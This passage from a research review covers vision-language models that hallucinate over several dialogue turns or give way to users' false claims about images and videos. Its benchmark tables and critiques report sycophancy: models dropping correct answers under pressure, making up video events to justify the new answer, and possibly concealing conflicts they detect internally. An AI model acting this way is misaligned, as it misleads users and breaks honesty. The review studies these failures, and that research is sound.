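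Turn 1 is a basic question, such as what an object is or how many there are. Turn 2 is about finer attributes and positions. Turn 3 is phrased as a question, but it is an assertive turn because it assumes something false. For the photo of the red bus, the question might be why the cyclist beside the bus is waving, when there is no cyclist.

The question in turn 4 refers to the false detail with a pronoun, as in "What is he wearing?" In turn 5, the model is asked to infer something from that detail, such as where he is going. To answer any of these three questions correctly, the model has to reject the false detail. In turn 6, it is asked to look closely at the image again.

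GPT-5 judged whether each answer had the same meaning as a reference answer, and its judgements had a correlation above 0.85 with those of three human experts. The table gives accuracy in percent for five of the eleven models.

| Model | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 3 | Turn 4 | Turn 5 | Turn 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 61.35 | 31.60 | 1.70 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 33.10 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 61.65 | 34.00 | 51.45 | 13.85 | 5.05 | 72.05 |
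| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 62.25 | 34.95 | 50.95 | 24.25 | 10.60 | 74.40 |
| GPT-5 | 67.95 | 38.95 | 46.70 | 51.85 | 49.35 | 77.80 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 65.05 | 37.45 | 61.25 | 59.45 | 65.15 | 76.35 |

These models date from 2025 and early 2026, except for LLaVA-1.5, which is from 2023, so the leading models of late 2026 may behave differently. Results vary widely even within this group. Qwen3-VL-8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash often rejected the false detail at turn 3 but rarely did so at turn 5. GPT-5's accuracy stayed near 50% from turn 3 to turn 5, and Kimi K2.5 was as accurate at turn 5 as at turn 1.

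### Does the history cause the fall?

Jiang and colleagues conclude that the false history suppresses the image but doesn't erase it. There is good evidence that the image isn't erased. Causal masking keeps later text from overwriting it in models like LLaVA, and all eleven models recovered at turn 6, which shows that they could still use the image after five turns. In their image-swap test, Shi and colleagues also found that a user's request to check the image works well.

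But nine of the eleven models did better at turn 6 than at turn 1, when there was no history to suppress the use of the image. The turn 6 questions are therefore probably easier, or the request itself helps by suggesting that something in the conversation was wrong. Either way, the size of the recovery doesn't measure how much the history had suppressed the use of the image.

It is less clear that the history causes the fall, because every turn asks a different kind of question. Accuracy dropped sharply at turn 2 in every model, before the explicit false premise at turn 3. Jiang and colleagues suggest that even a short history interferes with grounding. However, LLaVA-1.5's accuracy fell by about 30 points, or almost half, whereas a general exchange in EvalDial lowered it by only 2.5%. Questions about fine details and positions are harder, which would explain most of the drop.

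Qwen3-VL-8B's results at turns 3 and 4 are also hard to explain as snowballing. The model was right in 51.45% of dialogues at turn 3 and 13.85% at turn 4, so in at least 37.6% of dialogues it rejected the false detail at turn 3 and then failed the next question. A mistake at turn 3 can't have caused those failures, although mistakes at turns 1 and 2 might have contributed.

The turn 4 questions may be harder because a pronoun hides the false detail. Alternatively, the history may have contained false answers the model never gave. The dataset includes a correct and a hallucinated answer for each turn, and Jiang and colleagues don't specify which the models saw in the history. If the models saw the scripted false answers, the benchmark measures how readily a model accepts false statements attributed to it. The conference summary of *MM-Snowball* describes a different problem, in which one early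 mistake influences later answers.

Some of the results do fit snowballing, in which one error leads to the next. GPT-5 answered all of turns 3, 4 and 5 correctly in 23% of dialogues. If its errors at these turns were independent, the figure would be about 12%. Its errors therefore tend to occur in the same dialogues, but this could also happen if some false details were more believable than others.

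The appendix doesn't include a control that asks the same question without the conversation history. The closest test removed turn 1 or turn 2, and the same falls and recoveries in accuracy then appeared one turn earlier. Jiang and colleagues take this as evidence that snowballing doesn't depend on where the false premise appears. But the pattern would also shift if question difficulty caused it, because removing a turn moves each later question one turn earlier without changing its difficulty.

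Their remedy, CAVR, already computes a prediction from the photo and the current question alone, but they don't report that prediction's accuracy separately. A full control would also have to replace the pronouns, because nobody can tell who "he" is without the earlier turns. Alternatively, researchers could keep the dialogue and replace only the false answers with true ones of the same length.

### Image attention in a chain of agents

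None of these benchmarks tracks image attention from turn to turn, but *Visual Multi-Agent System* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) does so in systems where several agents, all running the same vision-language model, work on one task. Each agent receives the image along with text from earlier agents, so an agent late in the chain is in a similar position to a chatbot late in a conversation.

With LLaVA-NeXT-7B on POPE, the average share of attention on the image fell from 0.165 at the first turn to 0.099 at the tenth and 0.063 at the twentieth. It fell by 60% in the middle layers, compared with 21% in the first layers and 30% in the last. Most of the lost attention went to the instructions, which include the earlier agents' text.

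The measure may exaggerate the decline. It averages attention over all tokens, including the image tokens, which can attend only to the image and whatever comes before it. As the text grows, image tokens make up a smaller part of the sequence, so the average can fall even if every text token attends to the image as much as before. The share of attention that the answer tokens alone give to the image would be more informative.

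Yu and colleagues also report that the systems' accuracy began to fall in chains of as few as five turns, and that after twenty turns they did worse than a single agent. They link this decline to the loss of image attention. But longer chains also give agents more chances to make false claims and pass them on, and the experiment has no control in which the earlier agents' text is equally long but accurate.

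Setting some of the image tokens' internal values to zero, a direct test of their importance, lowered accuracy by less than four points in the deep layers but often by more than 20 in the middle layers. A loss of attention to the image is therefore more likely to matter in the middle layers than near the output, although this test can't show that the decline in attention over turns caused the errors.

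### When the history helps

Earlier turns can also contain information that the model needs. Cecchinato, Inadumi and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Seeing Isn't Resolving*, using 480 scenes in which a person talks to a robot in Japanese. The model must draw a box around the object the person wants, and its answer counts as correct if the box overlaps enough with the true one. Adding the earlier dialogue raised Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy from 63.5% to 79.0%.

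Nearly all of the improvement came from instructions that were ambiguous without the dialogue. Japanese speakers often leave out the object of a sentence, for example by saying only "pass". On these instructions, accuracy rose from 24.2% to 84.5%. It rose by only 6.9 points when the instruction named an object but the scene contained several of the same kind.

The researchers then changed the dialogue while keeping the image and the final instruction the same, a kind of control that MM-Snowball lacks. The table gives accuracy in percent.

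| Earlier dialogue | Ambiguous instructions | Clear instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 69.4 | 87.9 |
| None | 37.9 | 87.5 |
| Neutral turns instead | 36.2 | 88.7 |
| Irrelevant turns instead | 37.9 | 88.3 |
| Original turns, shuffled | 64.7 | 86.3 |
| Original turns, reversed | 60.8 | 84.3 |
| First two turns only | 48.7 | 87.9 |
| Last two turns only | 62.9 | 87.9 |
| Irrelevant turns added at the end | 67.2 | 88.7 |

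Replacing the dialogue with neutral or irrelevant turns removed the whole benefit, so the benefit came from the dialogue's content, not its length or format. Turn order mattered much less than content. When the instructions were clear, neutral and irrelevant turns did not lower accuracy, consistent with evidence that a small amount of neutral text barely affects it.

None of these dialogues tried to mislead the model, so the results don't contradict the harm found in the other benchmarks. But they do show that hiding the conversation from a model to protect it can also lower its accuracy. Without the conversation, Qwen3-VL-8B would lose more than 31 points on ambiguous instructions.

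## What happens when the user insists on something the image contradicts?

A model shows sycophancy when it agrees with a user's claim despite having evidence against it, for example by giving in when the user insists that a red bus in the image is blue. In some tests for this, the user rejects a correct answer that the model has already given. In others, the user states something false at the start and asks whether the model agrees.

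### MM-SY

*Have the Vision-Language Models Lost Confidence?* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2024) introduced MM-SY, the first sycophancy benchmark for vision-language models. It has 1,500 multiple-choice questions, 150 for each of ten tasks. The tasks are recognising activities, objects, scenes and sports; identifying colours, other attributes, positions and what an object is for; counting; and judging whether an object is present.

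After the model answers correctly, the user asks it to switch to a particular wrong option. In the suggestive version, the user encourages the model to consider another answer. In the euphemistic version, the user gently says that the first answer was wrong, and in the strong version, the user rejects it outright and demands a change. The table shows how often models gave up the right answer, in percent, averaged over the ten tasks.

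| Model | Suggestive | Euphemistic | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP-2 | 46.2 | 34.7 | 33.9 |
| InstructBLIP | 87.0 | 25.7 | 93.7 |
| mPLUG-Owl2 | 63.9 | 63.7 | 70.3 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 99.4 | 94.6 | 89.7 |
| InternVL-1.5, 2B | 75.6 | 66.8 | 98.1 |
| InternVL-1.5, 26B | 95.8 | 89.6 | 86.5 |
| InternLM-XComposer2, 1.8B | 33.3 | 20.2 | 33.0 |
| InternLM-XComposer2, 7B | 41.9 | 29.7 | 47.9 |
| Gemini | 50.3 | 50.1 | 78.9 |
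| GPT-4V | 30.9 | 30.6 | 56.8 |

The most effective tone varied between models. GPT-4V and Gemini gave in most often to a demand, but LLaVA-1.5 to a suggestion. On colour questions, which are closest to the bus example, LLaVA-1.5 accepted the wrong colour at least 92% of the time in every tone. The first request had nearly all the effect, since repeating it for up to five rounds raised the rates by less than five points in the three models tested.

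Li and colleagues conclude that sycophancy tends to increase with model size, but they compared only two pairs of models. The larger InternLM-XComposer2 gave in to every tone more often than the smaller one. The larger InternVL-1.5 gave in more often to two tones but less often to the strong one.

In the reverse test, the model's first answer was wrong and the user proposed the right one. LLaVA-1.5 accepted 98.6% of these corrections and 94.6% of the false claims. BLIP-2 accepted false claims more often than corrections (38.3% versus 25.6%). Neither model seems to distinguish true claims from false ones. However, the corrections only concern questions that the model got wrong, perhaps often because it misread the image. In those cases, a true claim would also contradict what the model perceived.

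To look for a cause, Li and colleagues measured attention in LLaVA-1.5 as it produced its second answer. For each layer, they divided the average attention per image token by the average per text token. This ratio is the inverse of the Modality Dominance Index. They compared the original model with two retrained versions that gave in much less often. The three models had similar ratios in the first 15 layers, but in later layers the retrained versions gave the image relatively more attention, and the version that gave in least had the highest ratio.

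They conclude that too little attention to the image in the upper layers causes sycophancy. But the version that gave in least also rejected nearly all of the user's correct claims, so it had mostly learned to ignore the user. A model that attends less to the user's message will have a higher ratio even if it gets no more information from the image. Increasing the original model's attention to the image in the upper layers did make it give in less, which is better evidence, but also made it reject more correct claims.

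Newer models still give in when a user denies a correct answer. *Spatiotemporal Sycophancy* (Tang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) tested this on questions about videos. On multiple-choice questions, Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy fell from 78.9% to 20.6% and Qwen3-VL-235B's from 72.2% to 6.2%, well below what guessing would give. Both lost less accuracy when they answered in their own words, with Gemini falling from 61.1% to 39.1%. Models often invented events or details in the video to justify the new answer. *Benchmarking Gaslighting Negation Attacks Against Reasoning Models* (2025) found similar results on maths problems with images, with Gemini 2.5 Flash losing 35.4 points on MathVista.

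### False claims about videos

*Stress Tests REVEAL Fragile Temporal and Visual Grounding in Video-Language Models* (Sethuraman, Khosla and colleagues, 2026) used 186 first-person videos and 2,232 false statements about them. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote true statements about the videos, then altered them slightly to make them false, by swapping the order of two events, replacing an action with a similar one, reversing a change such as opening a drawer, or changing an attribute such as the colour of a mug. In the test, a user claims to have studied the video carefully, gives the false statement and asks the model to answer only "agree" or "disagree".

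The table shows the percentage of times that people and models correctly disagreed. "Tuned" models have had instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, and "base" models have not.

| | Overall | Event order | Reversed change | Action | Attribute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans (400 statements) | 89.6 | 96.2 | 97.0 | 80.0 | 85.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.9 | 81.4 | 81.0 | 77.1 | 76.2 |
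| GPT-5-nano | 48.1 | 43.9 | 49.1 | 47.5 | 52.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B, tuned | 41.0 | 41.2 | 42.1 | 39.8 | 40.9 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B, tuned | 38.6 | 38.4 | 40.2 | 36.1 | 39.5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B, tuned | 32.9 | 33.7 | 34.4 | 31.2 | 32.1 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, tuned | 29.9 | 30.8 | 31.1 | 28.4 | 29.2 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B, base | 37.8 | 38.6 | 39.4 | 35.9 | 37.1 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B, tuned | 29.1 | 30.1 | 30.2 | 27.6 | 28.5 |
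| Qwen2-VL-2B, base | 32.4 | 33.1 | 34.2 | 30.4 | 31.8 |
| Qwen2-VL-2B, tuned | 25.7 | 26.4 | 27.1 | 24.2 | 25.0 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Video-7B | 25.5 | 26.1 | 27.4 | 23.8 | 24.5 |

Gemini wrote the statements, but that doesn't seem to explain its lead, because it scored even higher (83.4%) on statements written by Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The other ten models all scored below the 50% that random answers would give. Misreading the images would only bring scores down to about that level, so these models must also lean towards agreeing.

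### Deference or a habit of saying yes?

Every statement in this test is false, so the scores can't show whether the models defer to a confident user or tend to agree with any statement. A model that ignored the videos and agreed with 70% of the statements would score 30%, almost exactly what Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored.

The scores for the four kinds of statement suggest that the smaller models made little use of the videos. People scored between 80% and 97% depending on the kind of statement, but Qwen2.5-VL-7B's scores were all within three points of each other. If the model had checked each claim against the video, its scores would probably have varied more with how hard the detail was to see. The narrow spread is consistent with both blind deference and a habit of saying yes.

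Sethuraman and colleagues acknowledge that they need a matching set of true claims, and their dataset already contains a true version of each statement. A model that agreed with 70% of the false statements and 72% of the true ones would barely be using the video. One that agreed with 70% and 98% could often tell them apart but would still lean towards yes. Another control would be needed to tell whether the model is deferring to the user or tends to say yes regardless, such as asking about the same statement neutrally or attributing it to someone else. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) varies the attribution this way for questions without images.

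A study of chest X-rays shows why tests need true claims as well as false ones. Eldagla, ElShafei and Anter (2026), in *Uncertainty, Not Concealment*, gave models an X-ray with a written report that was sometimes wrong. When InternVL2-8B was asked whether the X-ray supported or contradicted the report, it chose "contradicts" for 0% to 3% of the wrong reports and 1.3% of the correct ones. Its verdict hardly depended on whether the report was correct, perhaps because it can't read X-rays well enough. Without the correct reports, the result would have looked like extreme deference to the text.

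The same problem affects the comparison between base and tuned models. Instruction tuning lowered Qwen2-VL-7B's score from 37.8% to 29.1% and Qwen2-VL-2B's from 32.4% to 25.7%. Sethuraman and colleagues suggest that the training amplifies deference to users, but it may instead make models say "agree" more often whatever the claim. Base models are also worse at following instructions, and if some of their answers were close to random, that alone would raise their scores towards 50%.

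### Attention to the video under pressure

Sethuraman and colleagues also measured how much of the last token's attention went to the video, averaged over heads, in three 28-layer Qwen models. They compared a neutral prompt with one containing a false claim. In the base version of Qwen2-VL-7B, the false claim lowered the video's share by an average of 0.019 across layers. In the tuned versions of Qwen2-VL-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the average drop was about 0.053. The drop in these tuned versions was close to zero in the first six layers and reached about 0.15 by the last layer.

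The two prompts differ in more than the false claim. The neutral prompt asks how many people are in the video and what they are doing, while the other says that three children are running together and asks the model to agree. Counting and describing people may require more attention to the video than answering yes or no. A true claim with the same wording would have been a better comparison. The number of videos is also unclear, because the appendix mentions 300 in one place and three in another.

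The drop is largest at layer 27, where visual input may matter least, so it is weak evidence that the model has stopped using the video. In the token-removal experiments, Qwen3-VL-32B lost little accuracy when its last five layers had no access to the image, although that was a different model and the questions contained no false claims.

Tuned models also attended less to the video relative to the user's words, even when the prompt was neutral. The ratio of attention on the video to attention on the user's words fell from 17.7 in the base model to 5.6 in the tuned Qwen2-VL-7B and 3.9 in Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Most of this drop reflects more attention to the user's words, which rose about 2.5-fold. That rise by itself would lower the ratio from 17.7 to about 7. Sethuraman and colleagues instead interpret the drop as a 4.5-fold reduction in attention to the video.

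### Does the video still affect the output?

A separate experiment on Qwen2.5-VL-7B measured the output directly. The researchers replaced the real video with a black screen or random noise and compared the probabilities of the first generated token. They used the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$\mathrm{KL}(P_{\text{real}} \,\|\, P_{\text{noise}}) = \sum_y P_{\text{real}}(y)\, \ln \frac{P_{\text{real}}(y)}{P_{\text{noise}}(y)}$$

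Here $P_{\text{real}}(y)$ is the probability of token $y$ with the real video, and $P_{\text{noise}}(y)$ is its probability with noise. The divergence is zero when the video makes no difference. They repeated the measurement with prompts that suggested an answer more and more strongly.

| Prompt | KL, real vs noise | KL, real vs black | First token's attention to video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 1.98 | 4.27 | 24.6% |
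| Weak suggestion | – | 2.06 | 21.6% |
| Strong suggestion | – | 2.24 | 20.1% |
| Assertive | 0.10 | 0.48 | 11.8% |

A KL divergence can be small even when the video has a clear effect, so Sethuraman and colleagues go too far when they conclude that the video does "no causal work at all" under an assertive prompt. Suppose the model answers "agree" with a probability of 95% after the real video and 99% after noise, and otherwise answers "disagree". The divergence is only 0.04, but the real video has moved the margin between the two answers by about 1.65 logits towards "disagree", the correct answer. This effect hardly shows in the divergence because the model is very likely to agree in both cases.

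The prompts are again not comparable. The neutral prompt is an open question about what is happening. The assertive prompt has the same figures as what the paper calls a biased prompt. The paper's example of a biased prompt is a multiple-choice question that lists four cooking steps and includes no claim from a user. The first token of a multiple-choice answer is usually a letter, while the first token of a description can differ greatly between a real video and a black screen. The answer format could therefore explain much of the fall in divergence.

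Replacing the video is an intervention, so it shows how much the video affected the first token under each prompt. It doesn't show that user pressure or lost attention caused the difference between prompts. The researchers describe their evidence as correlational and say that establishing the cause would require attention knockout or activation patching.

### Does pressure change the reasoning or only the answer?

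A reasoning model might reason correctly and give in only in its final answer, or the user's false claim might change its reasoning too. Islam, Okuyama and colleagues (2026), in *Talked Out of the Truth*, tested five proprietary and open reasoning models on clock faces, pathology images, maths diagrams and photographs designed to reveal stereotypes. They kept only questions that a model had answered correctly without pressure.

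The user then proposed a wrong answer in one of five ways: as a bare statement, as a belief, with great conviction, as an authority, or as what other people think. The claim came either with the question or in a second turn, after the model had answered. Three language models judged whether the tested model accepted the user's claim in its reasoning and in its final answer. The table shows the percentage of cases in which the final answer matched the claim.

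| Model | Bare statement, with the question | Average of all five, with the question | Average of all five, second turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-Mini | 78.9 | 43.4 | 44.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 60.4 | 40.1 | 51.2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 30.8 | 17.0 | 23.6 |
| Mistral Small 4 | 66.8 | 59.6 | 54.5 |
| Grok 4.2 Reasoning | 52.7 | 36.9 | 10.8 |

When a claim that contradicted the image came with the question, plain statements changed 58% of answers on average, compared with 24% for claims made with conviction. A plain statement may look like part of the problem, while "I am certain" marks the claim as somebody's opinion. When the claim came in a second turn, after the model had already answered, Grok changed its answer much less often, but Claude changed its answer more often.

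When a model gave in to the user's claim, it nearly always did so in both its reasoning and its answer. The rates of giving in for the two differed on average by only 1.4 points when the claim came with the question and by 0.8 points when it came in the second turn. To test whether the reasoning drives the answer, Islam and colleagues took questions on which a model had given in to all five kinds of pressure. They replaced its reasoning with the correct reasoning it had written without pressure, kept the image and the user's claim in place, and had it answer again.

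This restored 79.2% of the answers on maths problems but only 31.4% on pathology images. So on maths, the answer mostly follows the written reasoning. That fits the image-swap experiments, where models kept following their own text even after the picture changed. Correct working on a maths problem often contains the answer or leads directly to it, so the restored answers don't show that the models used the image again.

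Pathology also had the highest rates of giving in, with Claude's reasoning giving in 95.7% of the time in the second turn. But these were yes-or-no questions, and Claude had answered only 94 of 150 correctly without pressure. If its 56 errors were wrong guesses, about 56 of its correct answers were probably lucky guesses. A model that abandons a guess when the user disagrees isn't overriding clear visual evidence, so the pathology results probably overstate sycophancy.

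### Which models resist?

In *Gaslight, Gatekeep, V1–V3*, Shah, Singh and colleagues (2026) gave each of twelve open models 6,400 false claims about ordinary photographs. The models had to answer "agree" or "disagree", and if they disagreed, they received a second message that applied more pressure. The table shows the percentage of claims that seven of the models had agreed with after each message.

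| Model | After first message | After second message |
|---|---|---|
| SmolVLM-500M | 0.0 | 3.7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 7.8 | 8.5 |
| Phi-3.5-Vision (4.2B) | 3.9 | 23.5 |
| LLaVA-1.6-7B | 9.6 | 60.2 |
| Qwen2-VL-2B | 13.4 | 73.1 |
| SmolVLM-256M | 88.6 | 98.6 |
| PaliGemma2-10B | 82.3 | 99.5 |

Many models that rejected the first claim gave in to the second message, but Qwen2.5-VL-3B almost never did. Resistance showed no clear trend with model size, since the most and least resistant models had 500 million and 10 billion parameters. *Don't Deceive Me* (2025) also found large differences between models of similar size. After a user denied their answers, LLaVA-1.5-7B lost 20 points of accuracy and InternVL2-8B lost six.

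Some of the extreme rates in the twelve-model test may reflect response habits rather than resistance or sycophancy. SmolVLM-500M rejected essentially every claim in the first message, but all the claims were false, so the test can't distinguish a model that correctly identifies what is in the photo from one that always says "disagree". Two LFM-2-VL models of different sizes both agreed with 80.7% of the claims at first and then 96.5%, and BLIP-2 also agreed with 80.7% at first.

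Resistance also depends on the format of the test, so a model's resistance in one test is evidently a poor guide to its resistance in another. Qwen2.5-VL-3B agreed with only 7.8% of the first claims about photos, while a related 7B model agreed with about 70% of the claims about videos. The two rates aren't directly comparable, because the video claims were subtler and the models differ in size.

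Shah and colleagues propose that good low-level vision helps a model resist a user's false claims about an image. They used features from each model's vision encoder to predict brain activity in eight people looking at photographs. Models whose features better predicted activity in the early visual cortex, which responds to edges and other simple patterns, tended to give in less often (correlation −0.44). The correlation was not significant at the usual 0.05 threshold (permutation test, p = 0.071), and the early visual cortex was one of six brain regions tested.

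The correlation was strongest for claims that a visible object was absent, at −0.60 with a p-value of 0.040. But this was the only p-value below 0.05 among 30 combinations of brain region and type of claim, and chance would produce one or two. With only twelve models, some of which may have given default answers, the evidence for a protective effect is weak.

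## How does a model settle a disagreement between image and words?

Tests of user pressure mostly record which answer the model chooses. Researchers can study how a model combines the two sides of a conflict by varying the strength of each side and measuring the margin between the two answers. Vankadaru and DuTell did this in November 2026 with eleven open models of 3 to 12 billion parameters. They used images that contradict the model's prior expectations, such as a pirate with an eagle on the shoulder instead of a parrot.

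The model completes a statement about the picture, and the image "wins" if the model prefers the answer the picture supports. Most results come from WHOOPS, a set of 500 strange pictures. For each model, the researchers kept the roughly 400 conflicts in which it gave the expected answer without the picture. When the pictures were clear, the image won 64% to 82% of the time.

### An additive rule

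The researchers blurred the pictures or added noise, and measured the strength of the prior as the margin in favour of the expected answer when the model saw no picture. They then fitted a rule for each model:

$$\ln\frac{P(\text{image wins})}{1 - P(\text{image wins})} = a \ln \tau - b\,\pi + c$$

The left side is the log-odds, or logit, of the model following the image. Clarity, $\tau$, is 1 for a clear picture and $1/(1+\sigma^2)$ for one blurred by $\sigma$ pixels. The prior's strength, $\pi$, is measured relative to the prior in a typical conflict. The constant $c$ sets the log-odds for a clear picture and a typical prior.

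For LLaVA-1.5, $b$ is 0.22, so a prior 2 logits stronger lowers the log-odds by 0.44, which reduces a probability of 50% to 39%. The model's $a$ is 0.31, so the heaviest blur, 8 pixels, lowers the log-odds by 1.3, which reduces 50% to 22%. The prior would have to be almost 6 logits stronger to have the same effect.

| Model | Image wins, clear pictures (%) | $a$ (clarity) | $b$ (prior) | Variation explained (%) |
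|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 73.6 | 0.11 | 0.19 | 6.4 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 73.4 | 0.31 | 0.22 | 9.3 |
| BakLLaVA-7B | 74.3 | 0.31 | 0.15 | 7.3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 79.8 | 0.13 | 0.14 | 6.2 |
| InstructBLIP-7B | 78.7 | 0.33 | 0.18 | 8.7 |
| Idefics2-8B | 81.6 | 0.15 | 0.19 | 5.9 |
| LFM2-VL-3B | 77.1 | 0.17 | 0.19 | 5.4 |
| Fuyu-8B | 67.5 | 0.22 | 0.24 | 8.2 |
| Emu3-Chat | 64.1 | 0.31 | 0.23 | 10.2 |
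| Llama-3.2-11B-Vision | 74.5 | 0.22 | 0.24 | 6.7 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 80.6 | 0.16 | 0.09 | 2.9 |

Both effects were clearly above zero in every model except Gemma-3, whose prior effect was uncertain. The values of $a$ aren't comparable across all the models, because the researchers blurred the pictures at the model's input size for five models and at full size for the other six. When they blurred full-size pictures for LLaVA-1.5, shrinking them to 336 pixels removed most of the blur, and $a$ was close to zero.

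The two effects are additive, so a given amount of blur lowers the log-odds that the model follows the image about equally whether the prior is weak or strong. But this rule explains only 3% to 10% of the variation in outcomes, so it describes average tendencies and poorly predicts the result for any single picture.

The rule doesn't fully account for which region of the picture loses detail. Blurring only the object that contradicts the prior, such as the eagle, lowered the margin by 0.59 to 1.91 logits in ten models. Greying out an equal area elsewhere changed the margin by at most 0.13 logits. When the whole picture was heavily blurred, restoring just the object raised the image's win rate by 10 to 35 points. Sharpening the object in a clear picture didn't help, and cropping the picture to the object usually lowered the win rate.

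Vankadaru and DuTell also tested GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon. All three answered from the image less often when it was blurred, but the effect of the prior was clearly above zero in only one. The researchers had located the object in about 40 to 60 conflicts per model, and in those, each model answered from the prior despite a clear picture only two to four times. These newer models rarely make the error the study examines, and the researchers couldn't inspect their internals.

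### From the image to the answer

To trace the image's evidence through the open models, the researchers weakened it by making a grey version of each picture. They then copied internal values from the grey run into the colour run, a few layers at a time, to find where the change lowered the margin as much as the grey picture did.

The evidence was at the image positions in the early layers and mostly at the answer position in the late layers. The answer position began to carry more of it than the image positions 53% to 74% of the way through the network (between layers 20 and 21 of 32 in LLaVA-1.5). The share that travelled through the question tokens ranged from almost none in Fuyu to more than half in Gemma-3. This variation may help explain why studies of information flow disagree about where the text holds a copy of the image.

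Attention heads write some of the evidence into the answer position. The researchers replaced the outputs of the 20 heads in each model that contributed most to the image's answer with average values. This reversed 4% to 25% of the image's wins in seven of the eight architectures, compared with at most 6.5% for random heads in the same layers. In Gemma-3, it reversed only 1.8%. Most wins survived in all eight architectures, so other components must also carry much of the evidence. The size of the effect also depends on the procedure. For LLaVA-1.5, it was 10.5% in the main experiment and 1.3% in an earlier one.

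Amplifying the same heads threefold made the models follow the image in 12% to 33% of the conflicts where they had previously followed the words. Each model had only 31 to 72 such conflicts in this test, and the share of all conflicts in which the models followed the image rose by only 0.5 to 7 percentage points. On a second set of pictures, the amplification also made the models follow the words in 3% to 12% of the conflicts where they had previously followed the image.

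Removing the heads that favour the prior may work better. In *Vision-Default, Prior-Override*, Lietzow, Bitterman and colleagues (2026) found such heads in the second half of models from three families. According to Vankadaru and DuTell, removing them flipped 68% to 96% of the predictions that had followed the prior. That test contrasted different prompts, so the percentages aren't directly comparable.

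The evidence followed the same path through the model whether the image matched the model's expectation or contradicted it. The model seems to have no separate mechanism for handling conflicts, which may be why it is hard to correct the error without affecting other answers.

Two further interventions on three LLaVA models had this problem. Redirecting the 20 heads' attention to the contradicting object raised the margin on WHOOPS by 0.8 to 1.5 logits. But on NaturalBench, which asks yes-or-no questions about ordinary photographs, it changed accuracy by at most 0.7 points when the photo contradicted the model's text-only answer.

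The other intervention took a vector based on the text-only answer and added it to the image tokens. Accuracy rose by 2.9 to 13.6 points when the photo contradicted the text-only answer and fell by 2.9 to 11.8 points when the two agreed. Overall accuracy fell slightly. The text-only answers were mostly a default "yes" or "no", so the vector seems to have shifted that default without improving the model's use of the photo.

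### When the prompt states an answer

All these conflicts are between the image and the model's learned expectations, not between the image and a user's claims. The study's closest test of a user's claim adds a sentence to the prompt that begins with "Normally" and gives the expected answer. In the three LLaVA models, this cut the share of answers that followed the image from about 74% to between 16% and 19%.

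The sentence also strengthened the prior, but by the additive rule, that should have lowered the win rate by only 13 to 23 points. It fell by 54 to 57 points, so stating an answer evidently does more than strengthen the prior. Some of the effect may be copying, because the sentence contained the same words that the model then had to complete.

In another experiment, the researchers replaced each picture with one sentence stating what it showed. The sentence overcame the prior in 95% to 98% of conflicts, compared with 74% to 76% for the picture. The two cases shared 18% to 33% of their most important heads, several times more than chance. Removing the heads selected for sentences also reversed some of the cases in which the picture had overcome the prior, about a third as many as removing the heads selected for pictures did. Words and images therefore seem to share part of a pathway.

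### A Bayesian account

In *Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers*, Barua, Mahowald and Rudman (2026) studied direct conflicts between an image and text in the prompt. For example, a passage describes a grey sky, the photo shows a blue one, and the model must name the sky's colour. The 2,765 examples cover documents, everyday photos and street scenes, and many of the passages come from the tests by Deng and colleagues. The four main models are small open models from the Qwen, Gemma and GLM families.

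By Bayes' rule, each new piece of evidence adds to the log-odds between two answers, provided that the pieces are independent once the answer is known. Barua and colleagues allow a model to give more weight to one source than to the other:

$$s = \beta_T e_T + \beta_V e_V + \pi_0$$

Here $s$ is the model's preference for the text's answer over the image's answer given both sources, and $\pi_0$ is its preference given only the question. The text evidence, $e_T$, is how far the passage alone shifts that preference, and the image evidence, $e_V$, is how far the image alone does. The weights $\beta_T$ and $\beta_V$ are the same for every example in a dataset.

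The researchers fitted the weights on examples in which they had degraded at most one source, by blurring the image or replacing words in the passage. They then used the rule to predict the models' preferences on new examples with both sources degraded, and it explained 69% to 86% of the variation. Predictions that used only the stronger source explained 22 to 35 percentage points less, so the models combine the two sources rather than choosing one. The same weights also worked when the researchers degraded the sources in other ways, by blacking out pixels and making the passages vaguer.

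This rule explains far more than the one for learned expectations, probably because Barua and colleagues measured how strongly each passage and each image affected the model, whereas Vankadaru and DuTell used the amount of blur, which is the same for every picture. The Bayesian rule therefore describes how the two sources combine but not why one picture is more convincing than another.

On clear inputs, the text evidence was 1.4 to 3.8 times as strong as the image evidence in the four main models. This is unsurprising, because the passage states the answer, while the model has to work it out from the image. The table shows the averages for Qwen3.5-4B, in log-odds.

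| Dataset | Text evidence | Image evidence | Text, after weighting | Image, after weighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | 4.36 | 3.03 | 2.36 | 2.48 |
| Everyday photos | 6.13 | 3.01 | 2.61 | 2.28 |
| Street scenes | 4.77 | 1.65 | 2.27 | 1.17 |

This model gives the image more weight than the text in all three datasets, but it tends to follow the text on street scenes because the image evidence there is weak. A model can therefore appear to trust text blindly even when it isn't biased towards text. Among other models, Qwen2.5-VL-3B gives text up to 45% more weight than images, while its 7-billion-parameter version weights them about equally.

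These preferences come from the probabilities the models assigned to two fixed answers. When the models reasoned first and then chose between the answers, their choices agreed with the measured preferences 75% to 82% of the time. The passages were also descriptions placed beside the image, and nobody has measured how much weight these models give to a user who contradicts them in a later turn.

### Does a model that gives in know better?

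A model might agree that the bus is blue while its internal values still clearly indicate red. Eldagla and colleagues call this concealment, because the model detects the conflict but doesn't report it. They contrast it with uncertainty, in which the model never settles the conflict internally. Encouraging a model to disagree can help only with concealment, because under uncertainty the model has no settled answer to report.

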